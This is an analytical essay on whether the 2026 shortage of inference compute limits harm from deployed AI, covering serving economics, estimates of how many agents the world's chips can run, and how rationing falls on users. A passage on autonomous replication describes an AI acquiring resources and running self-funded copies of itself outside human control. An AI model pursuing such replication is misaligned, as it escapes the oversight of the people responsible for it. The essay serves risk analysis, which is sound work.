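# Does scarce inference compute limit how much harm deployed AI systems can do?

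## Inference compute and the argument that its scarcity limits harm

Inference compute is the computing work of running an AI model rather than training it. Each time someone asks a chatbot a question or has a coding assistant repair a program, somebody pays for the chips, memory and electricity used. In 2026 demand for inference compute outran supply, and AI companies began to ration it. This is a nuisance for most customers, but some researchers who study the risks of AI have seen a possible benefit in costly inference. If running a model is expensive and capacity is short, that may also limit fraudsters, an AI system trying to run copies of itself, and anyone who wants to set a hundred million AI workers to a task.

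### What it takes to run a model

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the making and use of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, its developers refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. In deployment, people use the finished model. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, but every use of the model requires further compute for inference. Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to a hundred times the compute. With older internet services, such as Google's office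 software, a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one.

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of a word long. Companies measure use in tokens and usually set prices per million. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, many models have written out long reasoning before they answer. On hard problems, more reasoning tends to give better answers, up to a point, so the price of a task depends partly on how good the answer has to be.

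Each user also takes up room on the chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains the mechanics using Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). At half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 500 gigabytes of memory. The chips must read them repeatedly to generate text, which would be very wasteful for one person at a time. Providers therefore batch users, so that each time the chips read the weights, they compute the next token for hundreds of people.

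Each user needs a separate KV cache, the stored record of their conversation that saves the model from reprocessing all the text for each new token. In Epoch AI's example, the cache takes about 280 megabytes for a user with 8,000 tokens of text. In the idealised version of the calculation, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips becomes more efficient with each added user, up to about 870. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used and each additional user slows the others down. With 25,000 tokens per user, the threshold drops to 130.

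Serving capacity is the number of tokens per second that a set of chips can deliver from a given model at a usable speed, which Epoch AI took to be at least 35 tokens per second for each user. The figure means little unless the model, speed and length of text are specified. To add up chips of different makes, analysts use a cruder unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets this at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total above 15 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit doesn't measure memory performance, and chips generating text often wait for data from memory, two data centres with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in serving capacity.

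Agents are also now a more demanding use than chat. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes a step with a tool, such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result, and picks the next step. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware test that replays recorded sessions, some as long as 200 turns, of agents fixing problems in real software. Each request carries between about 5,000 and 131,000 tokens of accumulated history, with an average of 27,000, while the agent often writes only a few hundred tokens per turn. The test increases the number of agents running at the same time until they fall below a set speed. The same hardware can support many slow agents or fewer fast ones, so any claim about the size of an AI workforce needs to specify how fast the agents run.

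With a closed model, the user sends text to the company that owns it. The company does the computing, and can charge for use, limit it, monitor it or refuse it. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and the developer can't refuse. A trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes of fast memory to run at all, so most people who want to use one will rent chips or pay a hosting firm. A 30-billion-parameter model at the same precision needs 15 gigabytes, which a good home computer has.

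### The scarcity argument

Put as four premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Doing serious harm with a deployed AI system takes a large amount of inference.
2. Inference is scarce: people want more of it than the available chips can supply at current prices.
3. The scarcity falls on harmful uses, and does not merely crowd out harmless ones.
4. The scarcity lasts long enough to matter.

So, for as long as it lasts, scarce inference compute keeps the harm from deployed AI systems below what their abilities alone would allow.

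All four premises have to hold. A worldwide chip shortage does not limit a harm that needs only a few dollars' worth of tokens. The premise about where the scarcity falls is the easiest to overlook, because a market can be short of compute while some users still have all they need. A ransomware gang, for example, can have enough compute if it outbids a university laboratory or steals the laboratory's password.

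Two quantities affect how long the scarcity lasts. The first is the fixed-capability price, the cost at a given date of reaching a fixed level of performance. Total demand can exceed supply for years while this price falls, because people keep moving to larger models and longer tasks. A harm that needs only last year's performance then becomes cheaper to cause during the shortage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same trend in training, where better hardware and algorithms keep lowering the cost of building a model of given performance. The second quantity is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Once an open-weight model has caught up, a developer can no longer control who uses that level of ability by rationing access, although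 the price of chips still limits who can.

*Scaling inference*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, is an early statement of much of the argument. At the time, running o3 at full strength on a single puzzle from the ARC-AGI reasoning test cost about $3,000. The post argued that if the most capable systems were going to be that expensive to run, terrorists who stole one would struggle to pay for much output. But it also estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, which suggests that this protection would be temporary.

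Ord later made a more careful case that costly inference lowers both the number of copies a developer can run and the value of stolen weights. Heim argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the number of "AI employees" an economy can field depends directly on its compute. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, at first thought that rogue agents might struggle to get revenue and chips. None of them defends the argument in exactly the four-premise form, and some are concerned with only one part of it.

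### What "limit" can mean

A limit may be a cap on the total amount of inference available. It may be a price, so that anyone who pays can get inference, but some uses are no longer worth the money. Or it may be a delay, so that the same thing happens later or more slowly.

Scarce inference compute can delay a fraud, make it unprofitable or cap its size. Suppose a scammer wants to send a million tailored emails, and expects to spend $1,000 on tokens and take in $5,000. If the provider limits each customer to enough tokens for 100,000 emails a day, the mailing takes ten days instead of one, but every email still goes out and the fraud is still profitable. If the provider instead sets no daily limit but charges six times as much, the tokens cost $6,000 and the scammer can expect to lose money, even if the provider has spare capacity. At the original price, the same daily limit becomes a cap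 if the scam works only on the day before a tax deadline, because the scammer can then send only 100,000 emails, even though more would be profitable.

In a Scientific American interview, Heim observed that AI companies in 2026 preferred usage limits to higher prices. A usage limit does little to stop a patient criminal with good profit margins, but the delay can still help if someone uses the time, for instance to repair the software an attacker is targeting.

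To tell whether a price limit bites, one needs the cost per success: total inference spending, failed attempts included, divided by the number of successful attempts. For a steady rate of success this comes to

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

The break-even price is the price of inference above which a use, harmful or not, loses money. Suppose an attempt at some fraud uses a million tokens, a million tokens cost $2, and one attempt in ten works. Inference then costs $20 per success. If each success brings in $50 and involves $10 of other expenses, such as phone numbers and bank accounts, that leaves $40 for inference, or $4 for each of the ten attempts. The break-even price is therefore $4 per million tokens, so the market price would have to double before the fraudster had a reason to stop.

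The example also shows why token prices alone are a poor guide to whether the fraud is profitable. If a better model succeeded twice in ten attempts with the same number of tokens, the break-even price would rise to $8, and the fraud would still break even if today's price quadrupled. Conversely, a model with a low token price can be expensive to use if it needs many tokens per task. Sebastian Mallaby, hosting the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as cheap per token but not per task.

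Break-even reasoning applies to people who want to make money. A government, a terrorist group or someone with a grudge has no revenue to weigh against the cost, so what matters is whether they can afford the cost per success.

### Three kinds of harm

Of the ways AI could cause harm, misuse by people varies most in how much computing it needs. At the low end, a shortage may not limit harm at all. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated how much computing models of under 30 billion parameters would need to produce the text, sound and images in past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes. Ten Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips first sold in 2017, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and they cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that such small models can carry out these campaigns successfully,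 so the estimates are stronger evidence about the cost of producing the material than about whether it works. Some grave misuse also needs little inference because, as Ord points out, a person seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon wants a few very good answers and can spend heavily on each. Long campaigns against well-defended computer networks may need more, since they can take many attempts by capable models. The argument that scarcity limits misuse therefore depends mostly on the premise that serious harm takes a lot of inference, which may be true of some crimes but not others.

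Autonomous replication means that an AI obtains resources and runs copies of itself without human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that such a system would spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles. The system would have to keep paying for inference as long as it ran. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) says that a self-funding agent's expected revenue has to cover inference, other computing, storage and transaction fees, with reserves for bad periods. In the arrangement it describes, each copy has its own cryptocurrency wallet and keeps what it earns, so each copy also has to cover its own costs. The price of inference could therefore matter more as a limit here than anywhere else. A population of such agents can grow out of its own earnings if the price is below break-even, but above that price the copies run out of money unless they get their computing without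 paying.

A large enough number of AI agents could overwhelm human institutions even if none of them were cleverer than a person. *Scaling inference* quotes a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky in which whoever builds the first human-level AI then uses the computing power that built it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A ceiling on how many agents can run at once directly limits this danger. Ord calculates that if reaching human level takes a hundred times more inference per task than expected, the developer can run one hundredth as many copies, or the same number at one hundredth of the speed. Prices and usage limits do much less to limit the danger, because the most likely operators of such a workforce are the companies and governments that control the chips. They set the usage limits for everybody else and can turn their own capacity over to agents whenever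 they judge it worthwhile.

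## How many AI agents the world's chips can run

Companies choose their usage limits and prices, but there is also a physical limit, which is the number of agents that the world's AI chips could run if their owners used them for nothing else. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a version of this limit, starting with the work that a single rack can do. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which belong to its Blackwell generation, serve Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. Those chips amount to about 48,000 racks and have roughly 40% of the computing power of all AI chips in the world.

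### How a rack spends its time

Serving a request takes two steps. In prefill, the chips process the user's text and build the KV cache. All of the text is available at the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens each time they read the model's weights, and how long this step takes depends on how fast they do arithmetic. In decoding, the chips generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must read the weights again, along with each user's cache, but they do only a little arithmetic, so the time depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the processors.

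Epoch AI calculated how long a GB200 rack takes to serve a batch of requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Processing the input (prefill) takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Generating the output (decoding) requires reading the model's 500 gigabytes of weights once per token, which takes 0.87 milliseconds at the rack's bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. For a 1,000-token answer, these reads take 868 milliseconds, however many users share the batch. Reading the caches adds 0.5 milliseconds per user, and the arithmetic of decoding takes another 0.5.

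If a provider ran the two steps one after the other, the arithmetic units would sit mostly idle during decoding and the memory during prefill. Providers therefore overlap them, a trick known as chunked prefill: while the chips generate answers for one batch of users, they use the spare arithmetic to start on the next batch's text. The time to get through a batch is then the total arithmetic or the total memory traffic, whichever takes longer:

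cycle time ≈ max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

The two sides are equal at a batch of about 869. With 100 users, a cycle takes 919 milliseconds, most of it spent reading weights, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, a cycle takes 1.3 seconds and the output is six times higher, at about 667,000. With 2,000 users, a cycle takes 3 seconds and the output is still 667,000, so everyone's text just comes more slowly. (Epoch AI's text also gives the decoding arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds rather than 0.5, which would move the crossover to about 1,090 users. The world total rests on a fuller calculation.)

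A provider can keep adding users beyond the crossover until the text comes too slowly to be useful. Epoch AI sets the minimum speed at 35 tokens per second, which is about how fast Kimi K2.6 runs on its developer's own service.

### From one rack to 48,000

The fuller calculation includes speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple decoding speed but does not speed up prefill. The calculation also assumes that fewer operations can overlap. It gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack and 36 billion for all the Blackwell racks together.

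Real racks do worse, because chips lose time passing data to one another and software never keeps them fully busy. To correct for this, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate for the GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens per second.

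The correction is the least reliable part of the estimate. Without it, the model overpredicted the test results by a factor of five on average, though by less in the high-throughput runs that resemble a busy data centre. The largest of those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figure for a rack is an extrapolation.

For the whole Blackwell fleet, the results depend mostly on how much text goes in with each request. Dividing by 35 tokens per second turns them into streams, meaning conversations that the chips can keep going at the same moment:

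| Tokens in per request | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous streams | Streams per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

The longest requests are 16 times as long as the shortest, but they cut capacity by a factor of 40. In prefill, the chips compare each token with the tokens before it, so the arithmetic grows faster than the length of the text. In decoding, the cache the chips read for every new token grows from 280 megabytes per user to about 4.5 gigabytes.

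Agents tend to use long contexts. Epoch AI took 25,000 tokens as typical for a coding agent's request, with some sessions running to several hundred thousand. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long sessions like these now make up most of the traffic that providers serve. The 570 million in the top row therefore applies to chatbots, and the range for agents is more like 14 to 170 million.

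The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single turn, as if the chips had to process all 128,000 tokens afresh. At each step, an agent sends nearly the same text as at the step before, plus whatever the last tool returned. A provider that has kept the cache from the previous step can skip the prefill for everything except the new part. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues assembled for their benchmark, more than 95% of the input was already in the cache. At that rate, a request of 128,000 tokens contains only about 6,400 new tokens to process. The chips still have to read the long cache as they generate, and the provider has to store each 4.5-gigabyte cache between steps. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that this rereading is increasing demand for memory, which was already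 in short supply.

A stream also differs slightly from an agent, because agents spend part of their time waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load, and the chips can serve other users during that time.

### Counting agents directly

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises a second Epoch AI estimate, from October 2026, for the end of 2027. The estimate is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because that supply limits how many such chips the industry can make. Li calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents one such chip can run at the same time. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

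The second step is much harder. Anyone with the hardware can measure how many sessions of an open-weight model a chip supports, but only Anthropic and OpenAI can do this for their own models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists the cost of an hour of agent work as another input, presumably because it gives some idea of how much chip time the work uses.

The world's chips can run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents on frontier models, the most capable available. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives figures by model, the lowest being 30 to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the highest 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model from China. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, who each work about 40. On hours alone, the frontier agents would therefore match about 140 to 720 million full-time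 workers, and the DeepSeek agents about 8 billion.

The two Epoch AI estimates agree more closely than they seem to. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year. Two years of that growth would raise the 170 million streams at 25,000 tokens to about 2 billion by the end of 2027, close to the 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the estimates cover different chips and models, but it suggests that the frontier figures are lower more because of the models than the hardware. Frontier models take more computing per token. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guessed that about half of OpenAI's price was profit margin, which would still make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run.

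All of these counts also depend on how fast the agents run. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from a November test of Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at the same time, it delivered 48,928 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the total fell to 804. In other words, running five times faster cost the operator about 98% of the output. (The totals aren't comparable with Epoch AI's figures for a rack, which are for a particular model and length of request.)

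### Workers instead of agents

A year earlier, in October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match in output on tasks its models could already do. The estimate assumed that OpenAI had hardware equal to about 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for some 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. If each token from GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took 100 to 600 billion operations, that hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

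People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If an AI worker used that many tokens for a day's work, OpenAI could run 80 million of them. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide mostly because it is unclear how many tokens a piece of work takes.

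Older estimates of this kind often divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI tried this too. A common guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ a day, and OpenAI's 10²⁵ would then support only about 100,000 workers. That is a seventieth of 7 million. (Epoch AI's text has 500 times smaller, which doesn't follow from its own numbers.)

The estimates differ because the two methods assume different amounts of computation per worker. If 7 million workers share 10²⁵ operations a day, each uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, around a sixtieth of the brain's supposed daily total. The brain method assumes that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do a person's job, but GPT-5 needed far less on the tasks it could do. The brain method's lower figure is still defensible as a guess about AI that can do everything a person can, since the remaining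 tasks may well need more computation. But nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a ceiling based on measured token use seems a much safer guide.

### How fast the ceiling is rising

The growth rate of AI computing power depends on whether one counts new sales or the total stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with a surge of about six times in 2023. They also mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The total stock has grown faster, at about 3.3 times a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's count, but that figure includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing at 2.5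 times a year, the growth of the stock will slow towards the same rate.

Capacity for running agents is growing faster than any of these. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index to replace ranking chips by arithmetic speed alone. The index, measured in GB300-equivalents, also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Combining the index with sales data, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power, the basis of the H100-equivalent, had grown 2.6 times. At these rates, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months and 8-bit computing power about every nine.

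So judging the ceiling from H100-equivalents would have underestimated a year's growth by almost half. The next generation may widen the difference. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that it does more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation. That is Nvidia's own figure, for a benchmark it chose to enter, and the new racks will take a while to make up much of the world's stock.

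### Memory, packaging, power and money

An AI chip needs a processor cut from an advanced silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins them. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing. Nvidia can therefore get more processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers for factory time, but there are few other buyers to outbid for HBM and packaging. More supply has to come from new production lines, or from designs that get more out of the same memory.

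Supply can still jump when a designer has secured its inputs. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the rise in units at about 65% from the previous quarter, and their total computing power rose more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

Chips need a building and electricity before they can run anything. Power has not stopped the leading companies so far. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025. Because the hardware also became more efficient, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. Still, Li and Bye caution that construction delays could hold back some of the hardware in their estimate. Epoch AI's memory data also count chips when they ship, and some of those chips may never go into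 service.

Money may be the tighter constraint. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course for capital spending of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If the 2027 figure is close to $1 trillion, spending will grow by about 30% that year, while the trend in computing sales implies growth of 150%. Unless each dollar buys nearly twice as much computing as the year before, or AI takes a larger share of the spending, growth in computing sales will slow.

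### When supply might catch up

Forecasts of supply mostly run to the end of 2027. The *Compute Forecast* that accompanied AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The stock has grown faster than that so far, tripling in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. A forecast of chip supply isn't enough to predict when the shortage will end, because that also depends on demand.

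Epoch AI's two estimates differ on whether the compute shortage will last. The May estimate has supply growing 3.4 times a year and token use growing about tenfold, which would make the shortage worse every year. The October estimate suggests that a glut is possible. Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the hardware serves paying customers, and calculate that what it could produce would sell for $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. AI companies' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year and, at that rate, will reach roughly $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Customers would then be paying for between a fifth and two fifths of what that part of the hardware could produce.

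Either prices would have to fall, or the companies would have to use more of their chips for training and their own research, or revenue would have to grow faster than it ever has. Falling prices are the most likely of these if the hardware arrives on time, and the shortage as it stands in 2026 would then ease around the end of 2027. That date is uncertain, and it would be later if data centres are delayed or the next models need much more computing per task. It also applies to prices across the whole market, so a particular company could still be short of capacity for its newest model.

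### Ten thousand agents and a hundred million workers

A large criminal operation or propaganda campaign running 10,000 frontier agents around the clock would use 0.03% of the capacity at the low end of the 2027 estimate, or 0.006% at the high end. Running that many agents on Kimi K2.6 would take about three of the 48,000 Blackwell racks of 2025 at 25,000 tokens per request, or 34 at 128,000. Even 300,000 agents would use less than 1% of the lowest figure for 2027. The operators may not be able to pay for the agents, and a provider may refuse to serve them, but the world will have enough chips to run them.

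Replacing a large workforce could use much of the available hardware. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If an hour of an agent's work replaced an hour of a person's, covering a 40-hour week for all of them would take about 24 million agents working nonstop. That is between 14% and 72% of the frontier agents that the 2027 hardware could support. If only a fifth of the hardware served customers, as Li and Bye assume, it could run 7 to 34 million agents, which might not be enough. And if the agents had to be available during the same office hours as the people they work with, the peak number needed would be closer to 100 million.

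Assuming that an agent takes one hour to do an hour of human work may also overstate how fast agents work. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work, which would take between 48 minutes and nearly eight hours to generate at 35 tokens per second. At that rate, the same workforce would need roughly 19 to 190 million agents, and the upper figure exceeds the entire 2027 estimate for frontier models. Newer models may waste fewer tokens, but they also attempt harder work, so it isn't clear whether the range has since risen or fallen.

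A much smaller number of agents could matter a great deal if they were concentrated in one field. AI 2027 forecasts a single leading company using 6% of its computing power to run a million copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 50 times faster than a person. That would be equivalent to 50 million researchers working at human speed, and the total supply of chips would hardly constrain it. But Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing research among so many workers and combining their results could cap the speed of automated AI research.

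The scenario in which the first developer of human-level AI runs several hundred million copies of it comes much closer to the ceiling. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. With the same share of the 2027 hardware, they could together run 7 to 51 million frontier agents, far fewer than the scenario requires. If the first human-level model took as little compute to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 380 to 570 million copies.

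## Who goes without when capacity runs short

Ten thousand agents would use only a tiny fraction of the world's chips, but for much of 2026 new customers had trouble finding a provider who would rent them even that much. Whether the shortage made anyone safer depends on whether it fell on harmful uses, which is the scarcity argument's third premise.

### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI puts annual growth at tenfold for token use and 3.4-fold for supply. The figure for use comes from Google's traffic and an estimate for all providers. Epoch AI also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily did so as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta reportedly do, they would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With the longest requests, the Blackwell chips of 2025 could supply about 500 million per second. Both comparisons are rough because they don't show how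 traffic divides between large and small models.

Customers began to notice the capacity shortage in March. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Scientific American reported that late that month, some of Anthropic's heaviest users hit their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools, such as the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began shutting down its video generator, Sora, while its coding agent, Codex, grew to four million developers a week.

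Chips were hard to rent too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. The new rent was still below the $2.70 to $3.40 that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives for the first half of 2023. But on-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a long contract, sold out in February 2026. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September.

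In May Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Claude Code's five-hour limits would double and would no longer be reduced at peak hours. But capacity was still a concern in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, and planned to remove it from subscriptions after an introductory period. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable. The Decoder reports that under a compromise on 20 July, the more expensive plans kept Fable 5 with sharply reduced limits, while customers on the basic paid plan got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by the token.

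Between late August and late November, rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. Rents then began to fall from their peaks. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays SemiAnalysis data showing that rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed.

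The shortage wasn't over, though. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) quotes SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer but still rising for some tightly connected clusters. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in making demand sound strong, but the company was also trying to rent chips from others to run its own model, Grok. If Musk is right, the shortage eased first for small customers, a group that includes most criminals.

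### Ways of rationing

A company that can't serve everybody can raise its price until enough customers leave. GitHub, for example, began charging by usage for its coding assistant Copilot in the spring. The customers who leave are those who no longer think the result is worth the money and those who can't afford it, such as many students and charities.

AI companies have more often set a quota for each account. Heim says they do this because quotas let everybody experience the product. Quotas most restrict heavy users of flat-rate plans, who may cost the provider more than they pay. Companies can also give people a product that is cheaper to run instead of turning them away. ChatGPT by default automatically selects how capable a model to use for each question, and Anthropic lowered a default setting for how much Claude Code thinks. Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to smaller models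 in a long shortage, and fraudsters can do the same. Smaller models are improving fast enough that everyday users may lose little by switching.

When customers have to queue for compute, those who need it immediately go without. In the spring of 2026, a customer ordering new Blackwell capacity could expect it in June or July. A company planning a product can tolerate that wait, but the capacity would come too late for a company in the middle of a cyberattack.

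Owners of chips also favour large customers. According to 凤凰网, nearly all new capacity for most of 2026 went into contracts of up to five years, because the big AI laboratories and cloud companies could raise the money for them. SemiAnalysis found that some of the larger chip-rental firms had stopped selling single nodes, which are servers with eight chips. Eight H100s have just enough memory to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. So a small group that wanted to run a large open-weight model on rented hardware, where no AI company could watch it, would have struggled to find a server that spring. This is probably the episode's best evidence for the third premise, but it covers only a few months. Some tenants were already subletting parts of their clusters, and by November SpaceX was charging small renters about the same as Anthropic and Google.

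The remaining method is to withhold a model from all but a chosen few, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Thin margins go first

Suppose two customers each spend $1,000 a month on inference and have no other expenses. One runs an extortion scheme that brings in $60,000 a month. The other translates instruction manuals for small manufacturers and brings in $1,200. If the price of inference rises by half, each has to pay $1,500 for the same work. The extortionist's profit falls by less than 1%, from $59,000 to $58,500. The translator goes from earning $200 a month to losing $300, and so stops doing the work.

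When the translator leaves, the freed capacity goes to whoever will still pay for it. If the price keeps rising, more customers like the translator leave. The extortionist is among the last to go, because extortion stays profitable until the price reaches sixty times the original. A shortage that raises prices can therefore increase the share of inference used for crime, even as the total amount of inference stays fixed.

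The outcome in the example would reverse if the criminal were a spammer earning 1.2 times the cost of the tokens and the honest customer were a software company earning 60 times the cost. Higher prices exclude the customers with the thinnest margins, whether or not their use is harmful. Under price rationing, the third premise therefore holds only for harmful uses with lower margins than most legitimate ones.

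That condition is hard to meet, because legitimate uses seem to pay well. SemiAnalysis estimates that businesses get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools, and concludes that compute rents could rise a lot before demand falls. It earns part of its income by matching buyers and sellers of compute, so it may be too optimistic. But even if the true return is half its estimate, prices would have to rise several-fold before ordinary business use shrank much, and a crime that returned more than ten times its inference cost would still be profitable after ordinary business use had stopped being so.

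The price rises of 2026 were far smaller than that. Chip rent is only part of the price of a token. If half the price is profit margin, as Epoch AI guessed for OpenAI, and the other half is the cost of chips, a 40% rise in rents raises token prices by 20% when the company passes on the full increase. A company may not pass on any of it, as Anthropic's autumn figures suggest. A criminal who bought tokens from Anthropic in November probably paid less than in August, despite one of the year's sharpest rises in chip rents.

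### Quotas and second accounts

Quotas look more promising than pricing because they don't depend on users' profit margins. An extortionist and a translator get the same allowance, and the extortionist can't get a larger one by paying more. But quotas apply to accounts, so one person can get more compute by opening several.

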